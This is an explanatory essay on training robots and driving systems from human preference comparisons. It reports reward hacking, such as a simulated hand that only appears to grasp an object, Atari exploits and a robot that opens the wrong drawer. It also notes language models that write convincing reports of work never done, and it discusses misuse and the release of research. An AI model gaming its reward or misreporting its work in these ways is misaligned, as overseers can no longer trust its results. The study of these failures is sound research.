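In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. This is reward hacking, but the reward model may have accurately predicted the raters' preferences, because people did prefer clips in which the hand seemed to have the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

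The endless Pong rallies of 2017 had a different cause. A program had answered the questions correctly from the game's real score, but Christiano and colleagues had stopped collecting answers too early.

Asking raters for more comparisons during training can correct a reward model that scores new behaviour inaccurately. If a rater sees the object from the wrong angle, though, more comparisons won't help, because every answer will contain the same mistake.

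In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested how much it matters to keep questioning raters during training. They froze successful reward models for nine Atari games and trained new players from scratch on the models' scores. The new players did not do significantly better in any game than players whose reward models kept receiving answers, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because they found behaviour that raised the predicted reward and lowered the real score. When the questions continued, performance sometimes dropped temporarily in the same way, but raters could mark down an exploit once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

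These old results from video games apply to current robots too, since robots that practise with Robometer or RoboReward also learn from a frozen reward model. The remedy is riskier outside a game, because a rater can mark down an exploit only after the robot has performed it, and a physical robot may break something each time.

### Accurate predictions for the wrong reason

A reward model can predict people's answers accurately and still have learned the wrong thing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. A program generated the answers from the true reward. The reward models predicted more than 90% of new comparisons correctly, but the robots trained on them did far worse than robots trained on the true reward.

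| Simulated task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, a robot arm brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Most of the recordings showed the spoon in front of the face, where the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position are the same number. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 20 but the signed difference is −20. The reward model had learned to favour a low signed difference, so it scored a spoon behind the patient's head above one at the mouth.

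In the feeding task, the learned reward totaled 277 for the worse policy and only 124 for the policy that fed patients reliably. The robot was optimizing its learned reward successfully, so poor training of the policy does not explain the failures.

More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but hardly helped with scratching. The scratching robot did much better only when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. When they added the kinds of error people make, such as occasionally picking the wrong clip, the reward models stayed accurate on new comparisons. A developer who judged them by that accuracy would have approved them, even though the robots' performance fell sharply.

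The recordings in these experiments came from an expert policy with random actions mixed in, so they showed little of how a robot behaves when it optimises a flawed reward. Tien and colleagues therefore also added comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour for 50 rounds, but the problem appeared to remain. This is hard to reconcile with the Atari result, and the studies differ in too many ways to identify the reason. Continuing to collect comparisons during training seems to be a useful precaution but not a guarantee against the problem.

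### The wrong drawer

More recently, *CriticHack* measured reward hacking on a physical Franka robot arm. The researchers trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. They then ran the policies on the arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
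|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects reset | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer looked good by success rate alone, but the robot opened the wrong drawer nearly three times as often as it did when trained on the simulator's measure. Wrong-drawer failures were 14 percentage points more common, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25.

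Robometer did not have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen. In simulation, the starting policy's successes scored 0.64 on average and its wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. Most other failures got nowhere, which pulled the average for all attempts down to 0.32. Training makes an outcome more common when it scores above the attempts it can replace, so both drawers gained. For a policy that stays fairly close to its starting point, a rough version of the formula is

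$$p_{\text{new}}(c) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(c)\, e^{r(c)/\beta}}{\sum_k p_{\text{old}}(k)\, e^{r(k)/\beta}},$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of attempts with outcome $c$, $r(c)$ is their average reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. The averages imply that its other failures scored about 0.18. With $\beta$ set to 0.5 for illustration, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong drawers. The measured figures after training were 27% and 25%.

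The formula also gives a warning before training starts. *CriticHack* ran the starting policy a few hundred times, labelled the attempts on the wrong object, and checked whether they scored higher than the attempts they competed with. This check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine main studies, in seven of them before training. To fix the problem, *CriticHack* returned every object the instruction did not name to its starting position after each simulated attempt, then re-rendered the images and scored those, so that moving the wrong drawer earned nothing. The fix requires a simulator to reset the objects, but the resulting policies kept their advantage on the real arm.

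Robometer learned partly from comparisons, but a program constructed most of them. A person comparing two clips would almost certainly notice which drawer had opened. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that robots exploit learned rewards, but weak evidence that they would have exploited human answers in this way. Other automated judges make mistakes more like the one with the simulated hand. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues describe an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt full marks, as if the monkey were lying on the towel.

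Comparisons help people convey what they mean, as when the simulated Walker stopped hopping on one leg after 200 answers. But they replace the engineer's mistakes with those of the raters and the reward model, which can be harder to find because nobody can read a neural network the way they would read a formula.

### Measuring when a reward model is guessing

If developers knew where a reward model was unreliable, they could ask people about those cases or keep the robot away from them. The evidence that disagreement among several reward models reveals such cases is fairly weak. Using this disagreement to choose questions worked poorly for some of the 2017 robots, and Ibarz and colleagues found that it did no better than choosing at random and slowed updates to the reward model. The drone experiments had too few runs to establish a benefit.

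Several models can also make the same mistake. If they all train on recordings in which the spoon stays in front of the face, they may all learn the signed difference, and they will then all give a high score to a spoon at the back of the head.

A blunter approach is to penalise behaviour that differs from the recordings. When Tien and colleagues tried this, the robot exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse. In the drawer experiments, holding the policy closer to its starting point only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures. Estimates of uncertainty may improve, but for now they cannot replace watching what the robot does.

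### Human ratings of rare traffic scenes

A robot that does what its trainer meant can still hurt somebody. Driving studies are a good place to look for evidence on physical harm because researchers routinely measure collisions, at least in simulation.

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) assembled 4,021 unusual scenes from the driving logs of Waymo, the self-driving car company. The scenes include animals on the road, cyclists losing control and a flock of birds. Such events make up less than 0.03% of driving. In each of the 1,984 scenes set aside for validation and testing, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths for the car from 0 to 10. Raters could replay 20 seconds of traffic, including what the other road users went on to do. The scores also rank the paths, as comparisons would.

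A new driving plan earns its score by resembling a rated path. Within a set tolerance it gets that path's full score $s$. Further away it gets

$$s \times 0.1^{\,d-1},$$

where $d$ is the deviation divided by the tolerance. A plan at 1.2 times the tolerance from a path rated 10 gets 6.3. Xu and colleagues calculate this at three and five seconds, use the best match among the three paths, and average the two results. No plan gets less than 4.

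The supplement to *WOD-E2E* compares this score with simulator results. A simulated car followed the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and measures such as collisions, leaving the road and progress determined the best path. The rater-based score picked the same path 82% of the time. The usual measure, the average distance from the path in the driving log, picked it 51% of the time. If the choice was always among three paths, random guessing would have picked it 33% of the time.

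This is good evidence that trained people can recognise better driving in dangerous situations when they have time and plenty of information. It is weaker evidence that the score measures new plans well, because the simulated car drove the paths people had already rated.

Some details of the score would worry a safety engineer. At about 40 kilometres an hour or more, a plan can be 7.2 metres ahead of the rated path after five seconds and still get full marks. That distance could mean the car stops on a crossing instead of before it. Because the minimum score is 4, a harmless plan unlike any rated path can score the same as one that hits a pedestrian. Raters start at 10 and deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Taken literally, a near miss loses as many points as one needless brake plus one hesitation, although raters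 may deduct more when several faults combine.

These details matter more once a system trains on the score. Poutine, an entrant in Waymo's 2025 competition, used the score as its reward for reinforcement learning and reached 7.99. AutoVLA, which used distance from the logged path as its reward, reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the measure of success. That is plausible, but the two systems also had different training data, and a high score on the measure used in training does not show that a system would crash less.

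### Aggressive driving and safe driving

Human feedback can also make driving less cautious. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrajHF, a method for adapting a car's planned paths to a driving style, and the researchers chose an "aggressive" style. They found suitable scenes using records of drivers taking over from the automated system, with the takeovers grouped into categories such as "too conservative". The reward depended on how close a planned path came to an aggressive one from the recordings.

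People compared paths only to evaluate the result. Five professional annotators reviewed 199 scenes without knowing which model had produced each path. They judged the tuned model to match the aggressive style at least as well as the original in 75% of cases, compared with 65% for a model trained by imitation. TrajHF therefore produced the style its trainers intended.

It is much less clear that the tuned model was safe. In one scene, a parked vehicle and vulnerable road users, a category that includes pedestrians and cyclists, are in the car's lane, and another vehicle is in the oncoming lane. The original model planned to follow behind the vulnerable road users, while the tuned model planned to pass them in the oncoming lane, which Li and colleagues describe as "more aggressive and efficient". They report an excellent result on a standard driving benchmark whose scoring includes collisions,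 but the model they tested was not trained on the data from their own cars that taught the aggressive style. They give no collision figures for the style-tuned model.

In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticised TrajHF for this omission and built preferences from safety rules instead. Their system first learns from a mixture of human driving and a simulator's safety score. A program then pairs a preferred path with a rejected one, without any person comparing them. The preferred path does well on both measures, while the rejected one looks much like the human driver's path but has a poor safety score. Training on these pairs teaches the system to avoid paths that look human but are unsafe.

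The table shows how each source of information affected three safety measures in simulation, where 100 is perfect.

| What the system learned from | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Staying on drivable ground | Keeping a safe time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Safety rules | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 |

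The preference pairs reduced the shortfall in collision avoidance from 2.1 points to 1.5. Rules alone did worse on collisions than human driving, because they produced aggressive and unreasonable manoeuvres. So human behaviour contributed to safety here through recordings of people driving rather than comparisons.

The system was trained on the same rules used to score it, so the improvement may be less impressive than it looks. On a different benchmark, Bench2Drive, it completed 30.6% of simulated routes in time and without violations, against 30.0% for the best competing system. None of these driving studies measured crashes on real roads. They suggest that a preference method teaches a system whatever goal its data contains, whether caution or overtaking.

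### Harm that a rater misses

Physical harm is often rare, and raters see very little of what a robot does. In the 2017 experiments, 700 comparisons of 1.5-second clips covered 35 minutes of behaviour. If a robot injured someone once in every ten hours of operation and the clips were a random sample, there would be about a 94% chance that no rater saw an injury. A short clip can also show a cause without its effect. For example, it may show a robot leaving a glass at the edge of a table, but not someone knocking it off a minute later.

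Even when a clip shows an accident, a comparison records only that the clip was worse. Suppose raters always prefer a harmless clip to one with a broken wrist, and always prefer a quick harmless clip to a slow one. Because both preferences are unanimous, the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two differences alike. Raters could also compare a quick attempt that breaks a wrist with a slow one that doesn't. That would show whether the injury or the delay matters more to them, but not how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, because a clip can't show a risk that small.

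Like the torques of the 2017 robots, forces don't show on video, so a firm grip and a crushing one can look identical. When Tien and colleagues' program answered questions about the feeding and scratching robots, it took into account how hard the robot pressed on the patient. A person watching a video could not have done this, so the study's results were poor even though its rater was unusually well informed.

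The opposite problem arises when the rater has information that the reward model lacks. Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the feeding robot's inputs, while the program answering the questions still used it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had the full information. Developers can fix some of these gaps by adding a force reading to the rater's screen or another sensor to the reward model, but only if they know the gaps exist.

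### When raters disagree

People also disagree about what is dangerous. Suppose 90% of raters prefer a delivery robot that passes pedestrians quickly, and 10%, perhaps because they are unsteady on their feet, prefer one that slows down. A reward model fitted to all the answers scores the quick pass higher by $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. A policy that maximises this reward will pass quickly every time, so the minority's answers have no effect on what the robot does.

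The views of a smaller minority may be lost even earlier. The 2017 algorithm assumes that 10% of answers are random, which means 5% will go against even the most obvious preference. If 5% of raters consistently object to something dangerous, their answers look the same as mistakes. Christiano and colleagues listed inconsistency between contractors, along with ordinary errors, as a possible reason why human answers often worked less well than a program's on Atari games, but for safety that disagreement may be the most valuable part of the data.

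When people differ in taste, developers can group those with similar preferences and train a policy for each group. In simulated walking, this has served people better than one shared policy. Grouping works less well when the person at risk is not the user. A car's owner may enjoy an aggressive driving style that puts the cyclist ahead at risk. Li and colleagues averaged five annotators' judgments of how well a path matched the style, but did not ask how the people being overtaken would feel about it.

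### Safety rules outside the learned reward

Developers don't have to put everything into one learned reward. They can limit a robot's force or speed separately, and the limit then applies whether or not a rater ever saw the danger. The safety score in *DriveDPO* shows one way to give rules priority:

$$\text{score} = C \times D \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2K}{12},$$

where $C$ measures avoiding at-fault collisions, $D$ staying on drivable ground, $P$ progress, $T$ time to collision and $K$ comfort. Because $C$ and $D$ multiply everything else, a plan that gets zero for collisions gets zero overall, however much progress it makes. In a sum, enough progress could make up for a crash. Shang and colleagues use the score for training, however, so a trained car is less likely to choose a bad plan but nothing strictly prevents it.

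Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on predefined rules cannot capture every risk and depends on an accurate simulator. Xu and colleagues point out that such scores need the precise position of every object, which nobody can supply for a flock of birds. The rules also penalise a car for leaving the road to avoid a collision, even though a human rater would approve.

It is sensible to use fixed limits for harms that sensors can measure, such as force, and human judgment for situations that the rules get wrong. An objection from even a few raters could also lead to a new rule instead of being averaged out. Robots would be slower and more expensive to develop this way, and much of their safety would be due to the rules rather than to learning from comparisons.

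### Lessons for other AI systems

The robot experiments have influenced how people think about overseeing AI. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a study of human feedback when raters see only part of what happens, uses the simulated hand as an example. It warns that training on feedback can encourage any AI system to behave in ways that look better to raters than they are. A language model that writes a convincing report about work it never did would be the equivalent of the hand in front of the object. The hand illustrates the problem, but it doesn't measure how often language models do the same or show how to stop them. Adding white lines to the picture helped with the hand, but there is no obvious equivalent for a long report.

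Recent technical ideas have often moved from language models to robotics instead. *DriveDPO* adapted direct preference optimisation from language models, and TrajHF borrowed a reinforcement learning method from the same field. The *CriticHack* warning rests on the rule that training amplifies whatever scores above average. Researchers had already used that rule to explain why human feedback can make language models more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

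Earlier work had confirmed that rule's prediction for sycophancy by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. *CriticHack* went further by testing it on robots with full reinforcement learning and making most of its predictions in advance. This was possible because a simulator records exactly which drawer opened, whereas deciding whether an answer is sycophantic takes judgment. The best argument for using robots to study oversight is probably that mistakes in the reward are easy to detect and experiments are easy to repeat.

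These studies provide no direct evidence that a safeguard developed on robots makes a more capable AI system safer. Christiano, Ibarz, Tien and their colleagues tested their methods on simulated robots and games, and the *CriticHack* experiments used only robots. A direct test would be to apply a safeguard that worked on a robot, unchanged, to a language model whose mistakes raters often miss, and count how many of those mistakes it prevents.

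## Deciding what feedback research to fund and publish

Nobody has yet run that test, so funders have to choose between feedback projects without knowing how much a safeguard for robots will help with other AI systems. Researchers then have to decide how much of their work to release, because a method that makes a robot follow its trainer's wishes also works for trainers with harmful wishes.

### Who pays

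Public agencies pay for much of the academic work on learning from human comparisons in robotics. The German Research Foundation, the European Research Council and Germany's research ministry funded Taranovic and colleagues' work on clip weighting, and one of the nine researchers also works at Bosch's AI centre. The European Research Council and the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded Merk and colleagues' work on an acrobatic drone. Company laboratories did much of the rest. OpenAI and DeepMind ran the 2017 experiments, Physical Intelligence trained the espresso robot, and Waymo collected the rated driving scenes.

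Military agencies fund preference and alignment research too. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges an Amazon Research Award and support from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory paid for *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), a paper on software that defends computer networks.

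*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations that support alignment research to fund work that companies have little reason to fund themselves, because that is where their money does the most good. Companies already want their AI systems to be useful, so a grant for making them more useful may just replace money a company would have spent. The paper recommends starting with the projects that reduce large-scale risks the most relative to how much usefulness they add. A funder with a large budget would eventually support projects with a lower ratio too, so the advice does not rule out all work that raises capabilities.

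More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda meant to inform funding. It covers only research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Like the advice from Guest and colleagues, it is a recommendation to funders, not a funder's own rule. It doesn't settle hard cases such as the table-wiping robot that learns to steer around glasses, which becomes both more trustworthy and more powerful. The agenda includes general-purpose models that control robots but excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which provide much of the evidence on physical harm.

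### What an impact statement leaves out

Large machine learning conferences ask researchers to describe the likely effects of their work on society. In their impact statement, Taranovic and colleagues write that their method may reduce the need for hand-written rewards but can inherit biases from the people who give the preferences. They expect no immediate harm because all the experiments were simulated.

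This is reasonable for a simulated arm that presses buttons and opens doors. But the researchers write in their conclusion that updating a policy on whole clips "directly maps to preference fine-tuning of large generative models". They didn't test this, and it may not work. If the method ever has a large effect on the world, it will probably be through language models, which the impact statement doesn't mention.

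The paper by Taranovic and colleagues appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and did more than the conference required. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), also presented there, quotes the conference's guidelines, which let researchers use a stock sentence as their impact statement if the effects of their work are well established for the field. Ball and Hackemann also cite an analysis of impact statements from a 2020 conference, which found that most were superficial and emphasised benefits over harms.

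A better impact statement would name the most likely way the research could have a large effect, good or bad, even if that lies outside the experiments. It would also be written earlier, since researchers now write it after they have spent the money and finished the method. A funder can ask for it at the proposal stage, when the project is still easy to change.

### A robot with a harmful trainer

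Suppose a security company trains a patrol robot and its raters always prefer clips in which the robot corners people. If the training works, the robot will intimidate people, and a better algorithm would make it more intimidating after fewer comparisons. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is the person or organisation whose intentions an AI system follows.

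Comparisons could make misuse easier because they require little skill. Merk and colleagues point out that a person can use them to train a drone to fly better than that person can, and mention search and rescue and inspection as uses for agile drones. The same advantage would help someone who wanted a drone to chase a person through a building. For now, an attacker would also need an accurate flight simulator, suitable hardware and the expertise to connect them, and could instead steer an ordinary drone by remote control. Difficulty expressing what they want is probably not the main obstacle for most attackers.

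The worry grows as machines become more capable. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider future AI that does virtually all intellectual work much better than people. If such a system doesn't share its operators' goals, it might take control away from humanity. If it does share them, a few operators could gain more power than anyone can be trusted with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both risks are especially pressing when the system is a robot.

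Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though some approaches could in principle avoid this. They put more hope in control methods, robustness and especially good governance. They suggest that a milder version of the trade-off between improving alignment and preventing misuse may apply to today's systems. Their argument supports examining each technique separately rather than treating all feedback research as dangerous.

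Whether better feedback training helps or hinders misuse of a robot depends largely on who can retrain it. A company can train its delivery robot to refuse when a customer orders it to block a fire exit, and a robot that follows the company's intentions more closely is harder to misuse. But if the company publishes the robot's weights, a customer can retrain it with new comparisons to obey the order, and the same improvement in training can make this easier.

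Ball and Hackemann make a similar argument about censorship. They describe alignment methods as tools that work for any purpose. A government could choose annotators who share its politics, brief them carefully, and train a language model on their preferences. The same procedure that makes other models polite would make this one promote the government's views.

Ball and Hackemann's evidence of actual misuse mostly involves techniques other than comparisons. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. Elon Musk apparently changed the chatbot Grok's political answers by editing its hidden instructions. A censor can usually list the forbidden topics, so collecting comparisons is a needlessly slow way to suppress them. They make a strong case that alignment methods in general can serve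 censors, but a weaker one that progress on comparisons has helped them. Comparisons might be more useful to the security company, which may not be able to define the menacing behavior it wants from a robot.

Ball and Hackemann do not call for a halt to alignment research, because badly aligned systems also hurt people. This also applies to robots with harmful owners, since an armed robot that follows its owner poorly may shoot the wrong person.

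### From fast jets to command posts

Military research makes it harder to say who counts as a harmful trainer, since many people want their own country's forces to have capable machines. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) set out to capture fast-jet pilots' skill in software. The defence and aerospace company Thales and Britain's engineering research council funded the project, and the team based its simulator on one from Thales. A simulated jet had to join another aircraft's flight path, chase an aircraft that manoeuvred erratically, and approach a runway.

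Bewley and colleagues expected pilots' answers to be expensive and hard to arrange, so they had a program compare the flights instead, using reward functions they had written. The results therefore don't show whether the method can capture a pilot's judgment.

The method's unusual reward model is a tree of readable rules, such as whether the jet is below a certain altitude. For the chase, the hidden reward heavily penalised flying below an altitude of 50 and favoured staying 20 units from the other aircraft. The best tree learned the altitude limit, and the jet trained on its scores broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. But an inspector reading the rules can see that the tree missed the preferred 20-unit gap, because the smallest distance in any rule was 43.3.

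Readable rewards improve safety, and they might also lead an air force to trust a system it would otherwise have rejected. Bewley and colleagues propose using theirs for planning exercises, pilot training and software testing. They tested chasing another aircraft, which is also part of air combat, but they did not test combat itself.

*A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat* (2026) describes a method for short-range dogfights that won more than half its fights and rarely crashed. A program ranks attempts by their sparse rewards, which are given only for a few important events, then adjusts the weights of the shaped reward to match those rankings. Preference learning helped this combat system without human feedback, since the program made all the comparisons.

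*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a research agenda from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes that officers guide planning software through demonstrations, corrections, ratings and comparisons between possible outcomes. It aims mainly to speed up battlefield decisions, but also to let officers catch risky behaviour and forbid certain actions. It reports no trained system.

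Two of the same researchers worked on a method for combining answers from many raters, which they tested on simulated walking robots. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, give each rater $i$ a weight $v_i$ and choose the label

$$\hat y = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the rater prefers the first clip and −1 if the rater prefers the second. The program estimates the weights from how the raters' answers vary together, without knowing which answers are right. A rater with a weight of 0.8 outvotes two raters with weights of 0.3 each. With simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, this usually trained better robots than a majority vote, especially when some raters were much more reliable than others.

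The weights can also reveal a minority whose answers consistently differ from everyone else's, which could help when only a few raters notice a danger. The earlier theory behind the method treats such a group as a "cartel" trying to distort the result, while Chhan and colleagues treat its members as people who may have different goals. A developer could use this information to protect the minority's views or to remove those raters from the pool.

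*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) criticises US military funding of basic AI research as a form of enlistment. It notes that talk of "human-machine teaming" reassures people that humans will stay in control of AI weapons. Human feedback could provide the same reassurance without justifying it. Someone who compared clips during training has no say when the machine later chooses a target, so their answers can't replace a human decision about whether to fire.

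These papers are good evidence that armed forces are interested in preference learning, but weak evidence that human comparisons have improved any weapon, because the experiments on jets, air combat and crowds all used answers from programs rather than people. Who funded a result is also a poor guide to how useful it would be in war. Merk and colleagues' drone, which had civilian European funding, flew fast manoeuvres on real hardware and is probably closer to military use than the Army laboratory's simulated walkers.

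### Five questions for a project

Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask how far a project would reduce accidents and misuse, how far it might increase them, and whether anything could offset the increase. They also recommend consulting outside experts and appointing people to argue against a project. For feedback research, five more specific questions cover most of what a funder needs to know:

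1. Which failure does the project address? "Making robots safer" is too vague an answer. "Robots open the wrong drawer because the reward model barely distinguishes it from the right one" is specific enough to test.
2. Would someone else do the work anyway, and how much later?
3. How far would it speed up other people's work? Guest and colleagues describe several routes. The work may produce insights that help build more capable systems, make existing systems useful enough to speed up research, or attract interest and money to the field. People may also deliberately use its resources to increase capabilities.
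4. Who gains, and who bears the risk? The buyer of a robot may benefit while a cyclist or a hospital patient faces the danger.
5. Can the researchers publish the safety finding without the method that makes robots more capable?

The second question is easy to answer badly, because the most likely outcome can be very different from the average one. The figures in the following example are invented. A team has a method that greatly reduces the number of comparisons a robot needs. There is an 80% chance that another group would publish an equivalent method 6 months later, and a 20% chance that it would take 60 months. The expected speed-up from publishing now is

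$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 60 = 4.8 + 12 = 16.8 \text{ months}.$$

The unlikely case contributes 12 of the 16.8 months, or 71%. A committee that considered only the most likely case would put the speed-up at 6 months. The expected speed-up would be 11.4 months if the chance of the long wait were 10%, and 22.2 months if it were 30%. The committee should therefore focus on estimating that chance. It could ask how many groups are working on the problem and whether the method depends on data or equipment that few of them have.

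A method that arrives 16.8 months early brings the whole field forward by much less than that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the method applies to 5% of robot learning research and makes that part 10% faster. The whole field then moves about 0.5% faster, which gains roughly two and a half days over 16.8 months. If the method also works for language models, a calculation based only on robotics could be far too low.

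The head start applies to benefits as well as risks. If the method also prevents accidents, publishing it now prevents an average of 16.8 months' worth of them. The second question is therefore useful for judging how much a project matters, but the other four are needed to judge whether its effect is good.

### Label-efficient training

For many robot tasks, collecting human answers is no longer the "critical bottleneck" that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls it. Reducing 500 comparisons to 50 saves 450 answers. At three to five seconds each, as in the 2017 experiments, this saves 23 to 38 minutes of someone's time. Even at 27 seconds each, it saves less than three and a half hours, while one round of training for the box-assembling robot could take as much as 160 robot-hours.

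Such a saving in raters' time does little to speed up robotics or make it safer, but it matters more when raters are scarce. The same improvement can help both a rehabilitation clinic, where a patient learning to walk in an exoskeleton may tire after a few minutes, and an air force, where a fast-jet pilot's time is expensive.

Some label-efficient methods also leave people out of the later stages of training. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used moment-to-moment ratings from 50 people who had watched simulated agents play three games. Each person gave 5 minutes of feedback on a bowling game and 10 minutes on each of the other two. Ji and Chen found that people's standards changed over time, so the same behaviour might get a good rating early on and a bad one later. Their program therefore compares only ratings from the same five seconds. It gets 45 pairs from ten ratings, and treats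 ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale as ties.

The agents then continued training on the learned reward after the people had left. When Ji and Chen combined all the raters' judgments, agents on the harder tasks did better than ones trained on rewards written by experts. This capability gain took a few minutes of each person's time, but the method saves time partly by reducing oversight. Atari agents learned lasting exploits under the same condition, when nobody corrected their reward model.

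Public funders should mostly leave research on general label efficiency to companies and ordinary robotics programmes, which have good reasons to pay for it. A safety grant makes more sense if the team commits to a specific use for the labelling time it saves. For example, raters could return late in training to look for exploits, or judge a few hundred clips chosen because something nearly went wrong in them.

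### Open reward models

A general reward model such as Robometer, which scores videos of many different robots against a written instruction, would probably have appeared even if any one team had not worked on it, since at least two other groups published similar models in the same year. Such a model could speed up more projects than a label-efficient algorithm, because a laboratory can download it and start training. Groups that can't afford to collect a million recordings gain the most, including university laboratories, small companies and people who want to train robots for harmful purposes.

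The safety case for such a model would be much stronger if its training data included human labels for broken objects and dangerous contact. A funder could make those labels a condition of the grant. Recordings of these failures would be useful even to teams that never used the model.

The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* revealed a fault in Robometer, and they needed access to the model. Outsiders can't easily run such experiments on a company's private reward model. This is the best reason to support an open model over a closed one of similar quality.

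### Tests for reward-model errors

The failure a project addresses is clearest when the project produces a test. A test can show that a reward model scores a spoon higher when it is behind the patient's head, or that the model's score changes when someone rephrases the instruction. Researchers can usually publish a test without publishing a better way to train robots.

Tests of reward models can still raise capabilities. In the RoboReward experiments, more accurate reward models tended to train more successful robots, so a company that uses a test to choose a better reward model will probably get a more capable robot. Tests would usually still do well on the ratio that Guest and colleagues recommend, because the added capability comes from removing mistakes that could also hurt someone.

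Public money should go first to tests that companies have little reason to build. A manufacturer will want to know if its robot opens the wrong drawer, because customers will complain. It has less reason to measure how often the robot frightens a visitor, or whether raters consistently miss a kind of damage that appears weeks later. Companies are also unlikely to pay for tests that could show their own products are unsafe.

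Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security, and recommend outside auditors and clear statements about whether a method will keep working as systems improve. Developers of a reward-model test could report how many failures it would probably miss, as well as how many it found. They should also keep some test cases private, since a company could otherwise train its model on the published ones and score well without fixing the underlying fault.

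Of the three types of project, tests have the strongest case for funding from a limited safety budget, followed by open reward models if they include labels for harm, and then general label efficiency. A particular project could easily reverse this order. For example, a label-efficient method for patients who can give only ten answers may do more good than another test for drawer opening.

### How much to release

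Full release means publishing the paper, code, data and trained weights. The main benefit is that outsiders can find mistakes the developers missed, as happened with Robometer, and the main drawback is that a release can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that the risks of open weights spread internationally and irreversibly, and that users can remove safeguards fairly easily. That warning is mainly about general-purpose models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A reward model that recognises whether a banana is on a plate is much less dangerous, so the benefit of outside checks should usually outweigh the risk of releasing it.

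Delaying release gives developers time to fix a fault or prepare a defence. It may also slow other people down, depending on what they would have done in the meantime. The table continues the invented example and assumes that the other groups keep to the same schedule whatever the team does.

| Delay before publication | Expected speed-up that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 16.8 months |
| 6 months | 10.8 months |
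| 12 months | 9.6 months |
| 24 months | 7.2 months |
| 60 months | 0 months |

The first 6 months of delay remove 6 months of the speed-up, but the next 6 remove only 1.2 on average, because there is an 80% chance that another group will have published by then. A long delay therefore has much of its effect in the unlikely case where nobody else has the idea. The best argument against delay is that it postpones the benefits by just as much. The researchers may also lose credit for their work. A delay makes sense when somebody has a definite use for the time, such as repairing robots already in hospitals, but a general hope that the world will be better prepared later is a poor reason for one.

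A team can also publish the failures it found and the evidence for them but withhold the trained model's weights. Other developers could then look for the same failures in their own systems without receiving a ready-made tool. However, outsiders can't check the findings properly without the weights, and withholding them does little to stop a wealthy company or a government, which can train its own version. It mostly holds back people with small budgets, including independent safety researchers. This option suits a robot policy with an obvious harmful use, such as following a fleeing person, better than it suits a general reward model.

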